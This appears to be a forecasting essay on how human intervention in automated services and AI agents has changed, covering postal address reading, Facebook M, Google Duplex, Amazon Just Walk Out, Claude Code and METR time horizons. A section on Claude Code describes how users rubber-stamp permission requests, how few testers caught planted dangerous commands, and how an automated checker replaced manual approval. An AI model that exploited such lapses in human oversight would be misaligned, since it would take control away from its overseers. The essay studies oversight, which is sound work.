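USPS could have avoided part of this work by requiring customers to print their addresses. Managers from Canada Post chose to do this instead after visiting to learn how the centres operate. USPS has made the opposite choice. According to its 2003 paper, its machines must cope with the widest possible range of mail, although at some point the cost of including one more kind outweighs the benefit. A postal service can therefore cut its intervention rate by changing either its machines or its rules for customers.

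Cost also affects whether the remaining faults get fixed. USPS has paid suppliers of reading software according to the dollar value it puts on each improvement. Keyers handled an average of 879 images an hour in 2022, so if an hour of work costs $40, each image costs about 4.6 cents. Halving the number of images they handled would have saved roughly $430 million a year in 1997, but only $19 million in 2024. USPS therefore has less reason to fix the faults that remain, unlike a growing robotaxi fleet, which has more reason each year to fix rare faults.

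The centre's manager, Barbara Batin, said that once machines could read the easier mail, keyers were left with images that took "a little more time". Yet each employee handled about 1.2 million images in 2024, compared with some 600,000 in 1997. Part-time work may explain some of the difference, as most of the staff in 2003 were part-timers. Still, the extra time spent on harder images clearly didn't cancel out the fall in the number of images.

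### Facebook's M

Facebook began testing M, an assistant inside its Messenger app, in August 2015. Users could ask it to do almost anything, such as book a restaurant, buy a plane ticket or argue with their cable company. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, the software drafted each reply, and a contractor sent it if it made sense or wrote a new one if it didn't. The software was supposed to learn from these corrections.

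Human reviewers therefore checked every reply by design. Without knowing what share of replies contractors rewrote, nobody outside Facebook could tell whether M was learning. In the same period, The Information, a technology news site, reported that bots on Messenger could meet only 30% of requests without a person, a failure rate of 70%. MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* shows that this was an aggregate for bots on the platform, many of them built by outside developers, rather than a figure for M.

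At launch, M had "a few dozen" human trainers for a few hundred users, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*. If that meant 36 trainers and 300 users, offering M to all 700 million people on Messenger at the same ratio would have taken 84 million trainers. Facebook knew it would have to reduce the ratio of trainers to users enormously, and David Marcus, who ran Messenger, said in November 2015 that the company had "a good chance" of doing so.

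Facebook didn't manage to fully automate its assistant, M. The test had reached only about 2,000 people when The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) reported that it would end on 19 January 2018. Facebook said it had launched the project to learn what people wanted from an assistant. It kept "M suggestions", a feature that offers to share a user's location when a friend asks where they are, or proposes a ready-made reply. The user can ignore a bad suggestion, so no contractor has to check it first.

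After many failures, Facebook also put less emphasis on machine learning in its other Messenger bots, which then began to work, according to The Register's *Confirmed* (2017). A bot that offers a few set choices is less likely to misunderstand its users.

M's closure is weak evidence that its job was impossible to automate. After three years of remote encoding, USPS's machines could read less than 2% of handwriting, and someone judging the technology in 1997 might have given up on it too. Several of M's tasks have since returned. In November 2025, Google began offering to phone shops for its users and to buy a product once its price drops (Srinivasan, 2025, *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*). Before buying, it asks the customer to approve the purchase and the delivery details, so the customer now does some of the checking that M's contractors did.

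### Google Duplex

Google introduced Duplex in 2018 as a system that phones businesses in a natural-sounding voice, at first mainly to book tables at restaurants. In May 2019, the company told The New York Times that a person in a call centre started about 25% of the calls, and that people had to intervene in about 15%. Android Police (2019) takes the 15% as a share of the calls that the machine started. On that reading, the share of all calls that involved a person was

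0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.36

or 36%. 9to5Google takes it as a share of all calls, which would make the total 40%. The newspaper's own test came out worse, since people made three of its four successful bookings, but four calls are too few to contradict Google's figures.

The software could have handled some of these calls. Google told Android Authority that it gave a call to a person if the customer's name looked like a prank, the phone number was foreign or the restaurant was in a hotel (*Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans*, 2019). It also told Engadget that it was moving to automation gradually out of respect for the businesses (*Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI*, 2019). Google could have lowered the 25% immediately by relaxing its rules, without improving the software.

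In 2020, Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* announced that 99% of the calls made by Duplex were "entirely automated". If Google no longer counted calls that a person placed from the start, the remaining 1% should be compared with the earlier 15%, which leaves those calls out, rather than the 36%, which includes them. Even on that comparison, human involvement fell substantially, from 15% to 1% in about a year and a half.

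The calls had also become easier. In 2019, Duplex started phoning shops and restaurants to check their opening hours, which usually takes less negotiation than finding a free table for six. By the time of the 2020 announcement, it had made over three million updates to business listings and more than a million bookings. If people helped with 1% of all calls, and none of those were about business details, then

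human share of booking calls = 1% / bookings' share of all calls

If a quarter of calls were bookings, people would have helped with at most 4% of bookings, still far below 15%. But the totals count calls since the launch, and the pandemic had closed many restaurants by 2020, so bookings may have been a smaller share of calls by then. If only one call in 15 was a booking, people could still have been helping with 15% of bookings, with no improvement in the software. More likely, the software improved and the calls also got easier, but the announcement doesn't show how much each contributed.

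Google's shop-calling feature still uses Duplex, with a newer Gemini model, and Google (2025) updated its instructions for the feature in July 2026. People are still involved. One of Google's help pages for businesses says that its automated calls to confirm business details are "monitored by a live supervisor" (Google), and Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts* says that some calls come "from a manual operator". Neither page gives the share of calls that involve a person. One supervisor might monitor a single call at a time or a hundred, and the cost of supervision per call would differ a hundredfold.

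The service also remains narrow. Its calls for customers cover appointments, restaurant waiting times, and the price and availability of products and services. Google offers these calls only in the United States, excluding Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska.

### Amazon's Just Walk Out

In a shop with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take what they want and leave without paying at a till. Cameras and other sensors track what each person picks up, and software adds the items to a virtual basket and later sends a receipt. People label recordings to train the software, and they also check purchases that the software can't work out.

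How often staff review sales at Amazon's cashier-free stores is disputed. The Information reported that, as of mid-2022, the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, compared with Amazon's target of 20 to 50. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which summarises that report, more than 1,000 remote workers labelled video and reviewed cases where the system had failed.

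The story spread in April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing the system from its US Fresh grocery stores. Dilip Kumar, the Amazon vice president in charge, called reports about the reviewers "erroneous". In a blog post quoted by GeekWire, he wrote that staff label shopping data and don't watch live video to produce receipts. According to Entrepreneur, Amazon also said that staff check only a small minority of visits.

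Amazon's denial conflicts less with the original figure than it seems to. Reviewing a recording after the customer has left is still an intervention if the reviewer settles what the customer owes, even though nobody is watching live video. The original figure may also count reviews while Amazon counts visits. If each difficult visit led to ten reviews, 700 reviews would come from only 70 of every 1,000 visits, a small minority. Press accounts overlooked this when they changed "700 reviews per 1,000 sales" to "700 of every 1,000 sales". The figure was also almost two years old by then. Kumar said human involvement had "progressively" gone down and that Amazon couldn't otherwise have opened so many shops at once. That argument is reasonable, but Amazon could have ended the dispute by publishing the number of reviews for 2022 and 2024.

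Amazon gave another reason for replacing Just Walk Out with Dash Cart in its grocery stores. People who buy a lot of food want to see what they are spending, but with Just Walk Out they see the total only when the receipt arrives. Dash Cart is a trolley that displays the running total. Customers can also notice a wrong item straight away, so some of the checking may have passed from Amazon's reviewers to shoppers.

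Large baskets are harder for the software as well. Suppose it is sure about each item 99% of the time, independently of the others, and sends the visit to a reviewer if it is unsure about even one:

share of visits reviewed = 1 − 0.99^(number of items)

The share is 3% for three items, which is within Amazon's reported target, and 33% for 40 items. A company could therefore cut its review rate by a factor of 11 just by moving from supermarkets to snack shops.

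Amazon said in 2024 that Just Walk Out suited "mission driven" trips for a few items, and that it would open more small shops for other retailers that year than in any previous year (Amazon). Jon Jenkins, an executive on the Just Walk Out team, had said that new types of store could need more human intervention, but that AI did almost all the work in small stores with the same shelf layout, according to Consumer Goods Technology. Kumar told Fortune (2024) that reports of the product's demise were overblown. That seems fair, though the surviving product has an easier task than the one Amazon tried in its grocery stores.

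### Drive-through orders and customer service

Presto Automation sold American restaurant chains a voice system that took drive-through orders. In late 2023, Presto disclosed in securities filings that workers in countries such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that its product eliminated the need for human order-taking, when most orders still required a person. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's poor finances.

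A restaurant manager might still have been satisfied, because if a worker in Manila corrects an order, the restaurant's own staff don't have to. An intervention rate that counted only those staff could be close to zero. The 70% figure is also a single measurement, so it can't show whether the software was improving.

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month, equal to the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the focus on cost had lowered quality and that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. Klarna kept using the assistant. The decision to recruit was about how good the service should be, and it doesn't show that the assistant had begun to fail more often.

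Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts faster. In 2025 it cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union replied that calls were rising and that managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank admitted that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant. Even the reduction it had claimed was only about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 people, so each call would have had to take up more than 50 minutes of staff time to account for all the jobs.

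### Sorting the outcomes

| Product | Earlier human share | Later human share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal address reading | over 98% of handwritten addresses (1997) | about 2% (2013) | Share fell, service survived |
| Duplex | about 15% of machine-started calls (2019) | 1% of calls (2020) | Share fell, service survived |
| M | every reply reviewed | – | Closed |
| Just Walk Out | 700 reviews per 1,000 sales (2022, disputed) | a small minority of visits (2024, according to Amazon) | Narrowed to small shops |
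| Presto | over 70% of orders (2023) | – | No data on direction |
| Klarna | about a third of chats (2024) | – | No data on direction |

Only the first row's classification is secure. Duplex belongs in the same group if its software got better at booking restaurant tables, which is likely but unproven. Facebook's M fits best among the products that closed because people still did too much of the work, but that reason is inferred from its staffing and very small audience, and Facebook gave a different one. M could also be grouped with Just Walk Out, because a narrower version of M survived.

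Companies narrow a product's task more often than the table suggests. Facebook reduced M to suggestions, Google sent awkward bookings to people and added simpler calls, and Canada Post made its customers print. This gives forecasters a reason to check what a product still attempts before treating a lower intervention rate as progress. A robotaxi company can also lower its rate by avoiding difficult streets, although customers will notice if its cars don't go where they live.

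### Which histories become public

A collection of famous cases will overrepresent failures, because most of these cases became known when somebody found people behind a product that looked automatic. Reporters have little reason to investigate a service that works without staff, and a company whose human share has fallen to 1% may stop mentioning it.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 100 products launch with hidden staff, and half of them later need almost no staff. If reporters expose 20% of the products that still depend on staff and 2% of the others, the public will hear of ten failures and one success. Counting only the published cases would suggest a failure rate of about 90%, when the true rate is 50%.

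Companies' announcements are biased the other way. Google volunteered its 99% figure for Duplex but gave the less flattering 2019 figures when a newspaper asked. Amazon said that human involvement was falling but didn't say by how much. A forecaster can't assume that the two biases cancel out, because nobody knows how many products have appeared in neither kind of report.

The postal record has less of this problem. USPS is a public body that has to explain its closures to staff, unions and Congress, so it published figures both when the machines were poor and when they were good. But it is only one case, and reading addresses is an unusually favourable task. Each image has a right answer, a national database lists the valid addresses, and a keyer can correct a mistake in about four seconds without stopping the rest of the mail.

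### What the cases imply for the three answers

The postal centres are strong evidence for the view that interventions shrink towards zero, in both rate and count. The number of images fell by about 96% between 1997 and 2024, a decline that a growing robotaxi fleet has not yet had to show. However, part of the fall came from people writing fewer letters, and a company that hopes to expand can't rely on falling demand. The decline also took 27 years, at an average of 11% a year, so a forecaster who predicted the right direction in 1994 could still have been wrong by decades about when the last centre would close.

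The postal figures are weaker evidence that the rate levels off than the surviving centre might suggest. The centre's workload was still falling quickly, from 4.7 million images a day in 2021 to 3 million in 2022 and 2.3 million in 2024. For there to be a floor, the unread share would have to stop falling, and the figures since 2013 are too rounded to establish that it has. The envelope addressed to "Grandma" shows that some failures will remain as long as USPS accepts such mail, but not how many. M and Presto don't show a floor either, because M ended after less than two and a half years and the 70% figure for Presto covers only one point in time.

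There is good evidence that work moves elsewhere, but much less that it does so without shrinking. USPS gives large mailers a discount for printing barcodes themselves, which shifts part of the job to customers' computers. When Facebook closed M, it offered the contractors other roles. It was adding 4,000 content moderators at the time, and Gray and Suri trace that kind of work to the growth of the web. Staff at the encoding centres moved on to packages, customs forms and data labelling for AI. But the centres employed 32,000 people at their peak and about 730 in 2024. Even if all 730 were doing tasks that hadn't existed in 1997, those tasks would have replaced only about 2% of the jobs that existed at the peak.

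## How much people intervene in the work of AI software agents

Companies that sell coding agents, which are AI agents that write and change software, have published figures such as how often users interrupt the agent. Robotaxi companies keep similar figures secret. The best-documented coding agent is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. Its experienced users approve fewer steps than beginners do but interrupt more often, so whether people seem to be intervening less depends on whether an analyst counts approvals or interruptions.

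### Where a person can act

A session starts when the user types a request, such as to fix a bug. The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, it stops to ask a question, or the user interrupts. Anthropic calls this stretch of work a turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each request led to around ten actions on average.

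Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users can also interrupt the agent in the middle of a turn, correct it between turns, and review the finished work. On a team, a colleague often does this review on a pull request, which is a set of changes proposed for the shared code.

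Much of what users do in a session isn't intervention. Anthropic had a model list the decisions in each session and judge who made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A user who decides what to build isn't intervening, because nobody meant the agent to make that choice. Users' execution decisions come closer to intervention, though some are preferences that the agent couldn't have known, such as which programming language to use.

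### What an approval is worth

A drop in the number of steps users approve one by one doesn't by itself show why they approve fewer. They may trust the agent more, they may be tired of reading the requests, or the agent may be taking fewer steps that need a decision.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence of inattention among users. They approved 97% of permission requests, which would be reasonable if nearly all the commands were harmless. But they rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently read plans more carefully than permission requests.

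To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

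The testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they reviewed more requests, so a session with 60 approvals may involve less real supervision than one with five. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making a case for the checker, but neither point easily explains the decline.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the checker the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The checker now decides on most actions, and manual approval returns only if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Manual approvals per session will have fallen sharply that month whether or not the agent had improved. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions already began in a mode that skips permission requests.

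### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on how intervention changes as users gain experience. It followed people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

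According to Anthropic, beginners check each of the agent's steps before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong.

As a rough example, a user who approves every step in a session of four turns, with ten actions each, makes up to 40 decisions, though fewer in practice because reading a file needs no permission. This user also interrupts 5% of turns, or once every five sessions. A user who lets the agent act without approval and interrupts 9% of turns does so about once every three sessions. An analyst who counted only interruptions would conclude that the second user's agent needed almost twice as much help, even though the total number of human acts is more than 90% lower.

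Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the data are also consistent with others. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within five months of signing up averaged about five a day, and may have worked differently from the start. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions regardless of how they supervised. And the averages don't show that the people who stopped approving steps are the same people who interrupt more.

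In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. Another 5% came from users who had changed their minds, which no improvement in the agent could prevent. When the agent stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and in 12% of cases it lacked a password or other access. A company could avoid many of the access requests by giving the agent more permissions, at some risk.

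Users can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it. Nuro, the self-driving company, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the results in the morning. Their interruption rate during the night is presumably zero, whatever the quality of the work. Anthropic's studies of Claude Code sessions leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. The figures therefore omit the work with the least human involvement, much as California's reports omitted Waymo's driverless miles.

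### How long agents work without a person

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, according to Anthropic. The longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. The growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that it came partly from users making more use of what the software could already do.

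Anthropic's staff provide more direct evidence that the intervention rate can fall. Between August and December 2025, their interventions dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But these users work for the company that makes the agent, and part of the fall may come from their learning to instruct it.

### Why 80% success matters more than 50%

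METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures what agents can do without help. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff pay skilled people to do a set of software tasks and record how long they take. They then run the agent on each task six times and fit a curve to its success rate:

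success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the horizon at 50% success, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs by itself, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that in early 2025 the best models could complete about half of the tasks that take a person around 110 minutes, and that this task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), shows that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week,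 and that the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A 50% horizon describes tasks on which the agent fails half the time. If a team gives an agent 100 tasks of that length, someone has to fix 50 of them. For tasks at the 80% horizon, the number is 20, and at the 99% horizon it is one. Until success is very common, someone also has to check all 100, because otherwise nobody knows which ones failed.

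In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%. With these estimates, the formula gives b ≈ 0.53, which would make the horizon at 99% about nine seconds.

That last number shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Going from a 30-minute horizon to a five-hour one is therefore much harder than going from three minutes to 30, though both are tenfold gains.

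Optimists can reply that the time horizon's growth rate matters more than its current length. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates, and expects the same at higher ones. If the 99% horizon was nine seconds in February 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach one hour in a little over two and a half years.

The trend in time horizons is also more certain than their level. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a revised 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

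A bigger problem for forecasting interventions is that METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an older agent's code passed the tests written by a project's maintainers 38% of the time, but none of the pull requests that reviewers examined was fit to merge as it stood. Agents have improved greatly since then, but Faisal reports that in the November 2026 update they still fell short of people on work that requires judgement.

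### Better agents, harder work

In METR's formula, the success rate depends on t / h, the length of the task relative to the horizon. If an agent's horizon grows fourfold and its users respond by giving it tasks four times as long, it will need help exactly as often as before. With b = 0.5 and invented horizons:

| | Old agent | New agent, same tasks | New agent, longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
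| Length of each task | 1 hour | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Tasks needing help, out of 100 | 33 | 20 | 33 |
| Human working time the 100 tasks represent | 100 hours | 100 hours | 400 hours |
| Tasks needing help per 100 hours of work | 33 | 20 | 8 |

The agent seems to have made no progress in interventions per task, but its interventions per unit of work have fallen by three quarters. The user may still not notice much relief, because working out what went wrong in a four-hour task probably takes longer than in a one-hour task.

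Users do seem to behave this way. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports a nearly tenfold rise, in the first half of 2026, in the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions with freelance job postings and estimated that the average session's value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

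The way round this problem is to compare tasks of similar difficulty over time. OpenAI has done so for its own researchers, using a model to estimate how long a person would need for each task. The results from its November 2026 report, given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), are the best evidence so far that agents need less help with the same kind of work:

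| Human time needed | Completed without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The share of tasks completed without help at least doubled in seven months. The share that the agent either failed or completed only with help is more useful for forecasting when interventions will end. It fell from 77% to 54% for the shorter tasks and from 87% to 65% for the longer ones. At the same pace, it would halve about every 14 to 17 months, a rapid decline that would still leave a lot of human work for several years.

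A task's difficulty depends on the type of work as well as its length. OpenAI's estimated success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers delegated more monitoring, the overall success rate would rise without any change in the agent.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that METR's horizons are too optimistic as a guide to everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives ratios that imply OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on research tasks of about 12 minutes, while extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives almost 27 hours. The essay also considers the objection that no agent will ever reach 80% if more than a fifth of researchers' requests are impossible. But a gap of more than a hundredfold seems too large for impossible requests to explain fully.

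People can also use each gain in reliability to run more agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff were getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work by August 2026. A researcher who goes from one agent to four, each needing help half as often, has to intervene twice as often.

### After the agent finishes

An agent can complete its task without interruption and still leave work for whoever reviews the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that developers later undid didn't rise.

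The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Because there were more pull requests overall, people still reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before. The number with no human review grew roughly ninefold.

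Human reviews also became less thorough. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment, much as users click through permission requests. The steady revert rate suggests that this did little immediate damage, perhaps because the AI reviewers caught the faults or because human reviewers had rarely caught serious ones. But developers revert only the mistakes they notice, and with three times as many pull requests, a steady revert rate still means three times as many reversals.

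Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. For pull requests from people who run fleets of agents, it dropped below 30%. This group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, so part of the gap predates the agents.

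Not all pull requests from agents are reviewed so lightly. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that they merge faster than human ones on average, but that those from four of the five agents studied get more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. Reviewers may be approving simple changes quickly and spending the time they save on difficult ones, a pattern that an average per pull request would hide.

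The extra code also doesn't lead to a proportional increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With the most autonomous agents, commits, or saved changes, rose by 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means AI is a poor substitute for people in the process as a whole. If AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would use only about 2.5% more of it per hour of human work.

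Because commits rose 180% and releases only 30%, each release now involves more than twice as many commits as before. If every commit took as long to review as it used to, the human time spent reviewing each release would also more than double. To avoid this, a team has to leave more than half of its commits unreviewed, review them faster, or have software review them, as the company in He and colleagues' study increasingly did.

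## What intervention records can predict about autonomy

Some forecasts based on California's disengagement reports held up for a year or so, but over five years similar methods were wrong by a factor of ten or more. These reports are the best material for testing whether past intervention rates can predict when a system will need almost no help, because they cover ten years and anyone can now compare old forecasts with later reports.

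### One disengagement ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested short-range forecasts in an earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), by fitting eight reliability growth models to Waymo's reports. After each disengagement, they used the models to forecast the median distance to the next one, which the cars had an even chance of exceeding. The reports gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated the process to check whether the placement affected the results.

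They then checked the forecasts against what happened. When a model gives a 30% chance of a disengagement within a certain distance, a disengagement should occur about 30% of the time. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers therefore recalibrated them, using each model's past errors to correct its next forecast. This greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together, though the model with the least bias became slightly too pessimistic.

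Their best estimate of the median distance between disengagements was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If disengagements come at random, the average is about 1.44 times the median, or roughly 10,000 to 11,500 miles. Waymo reported an average of 11,017 miles for 2018.

How impressive the estimate is depends on when the data ended. The paper reports using 51 months of data, which would include 2018, but its total of 528 disengagements is exactly the number Waymo reported up to November 2017. If the data ended then, the estimate predicted a year in which the average almost doubled, but if they included 2018, it only described the year just past.

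Zhao and colleagues don't base safety claims on such forecasts, because a safety claim needs a forecast for the latest update. If that update made the car much worse, the forecast wouldn't change until the next failure.

### Two curves that fit equally well

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) used better data in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, because from December 2017 companies reported the exact date of each disengagement. They modelled four companies' disengagements over two years as random events whose frequency depends on the date and how far each car drives.

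| Company | Cars | Test miles | Disengagements | Fitted rate per 1,000 miles, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony.ai | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | constant at about 0.6 |

Pony.ai's hundredfold improvement is less certain than it looks, because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. Cars within each fleet hardly differed, as expected if they ran the same software.

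The researchers tried three standard curves and a more flexible one, and judged them by how well they fit those same two years. They didn't publish forecasts, but their curves can be extended and checked against later reports. Zoox's constant rate implies one disengagement per 1,700 miles. That was close to the one per 1,627 miles Zoox reported for 2020, but in 2022 the company reported one per 26,292 miles, so the two flat years didn't mean the rate had reached its minimum.

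For Waymo, the best of the standard curves was the Gompertz, in which the rate eventually falls by a fixed percentage each year, in this case about 60%. With the published parameters, it gives:

| Year | Miles per disengagement from the Gompertz curve | Reported by Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 25,000 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | about 57,000 | about 7,900 |
| 2025 | about 2 million | 19,234 |

Another curve, the Musa-Okumoto, fitted Waymo's two years of data almost exactly as well. In that curve, the rate falls more and more slowly. If it starts at one disengagement per 10,000 miles and halves in two years, it falls only to about one per 47,000 miles by 2025. Two years of data couldn't distinguish the two curves, but their forecasts for 2025 differ by a factor of more than 40, so the long-range forecast depends largely on which curve is chosen.

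### Waymo's progress extended to 2025

A forecaster could also skip the models and assume that progress continues at the same percentage each year. Waymo went from 5,128 miles per disengagement in 2016 to 29,945 in 2020, an improvement of about 55% a year. Five more years at that pace would give

29,945 × (29,945 / 5,128)^(5/4) ≈ 272,000 miles

The reported figure for 2025 was 19,234, so the forecast is 14 times too high. Other starting and ending years give very different answers:

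| Years used | Improvement per year | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2020 | 89% | 721,000 miles |
| 2016 to 2020 | 55% | 272,000 miles |
| 2016 to 2019 | 37% | 88,000 miles |
| None, assuming no change after 2020 | 0% | 29,945 miles |

Assuming no progress gave the closest prediction. The software may still have improved, because Waymo had moved most of its California driving out of the reports by 2025.

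The same trend gives a poor forecast of when cars could do without a safety driver. A cautious forecaster in 2020 might have expected safety drivers to stay until disengagements were as rare as human drivers' crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gave the American rate as 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 526,000 miles. If Waymo's distance between disengagements had kept growing by 55% a year, it would have reached that figure around the end of 2026.

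Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the American road safety institute IIHS. By early 2026, Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week. The trend therefore predicted far fewer disengagements than occurred, and it predicted driverless service about six years too late.

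### What happens when no one acts

Both errors are possible because a safety driver's takeovers don't all prevent the same thing. What matters for removing the driver is how often the car would crash without one:

crashes per mile without a driver = takeovers per mile × share of them that would otherwise end in a crash

Suppose two fleets each need a takeover every 20,000 miles. In the first, half of these situations would end in a crash if nobody acted, so without safety drivers the cars would crash every 40,000 miles. In the second, the cars stop safely 99.9% of the time, so they would crash every 20 million miles. The second company could remove its safety drivers even though its cars need help just as often, but it would still need remote staff and retrieval crews for the stopped cars.

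A company can therefore reach driverless service by making its cars better at stopping, without reducing how often they get into difficulty. A count of takeovers also leaves out the crashes that a safety driver would have failed to prevent, so the company must add those separately.

Stopping can also be risky. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, each serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo may have contributed to a crash, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long.

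In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it. After more than two minutes, a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

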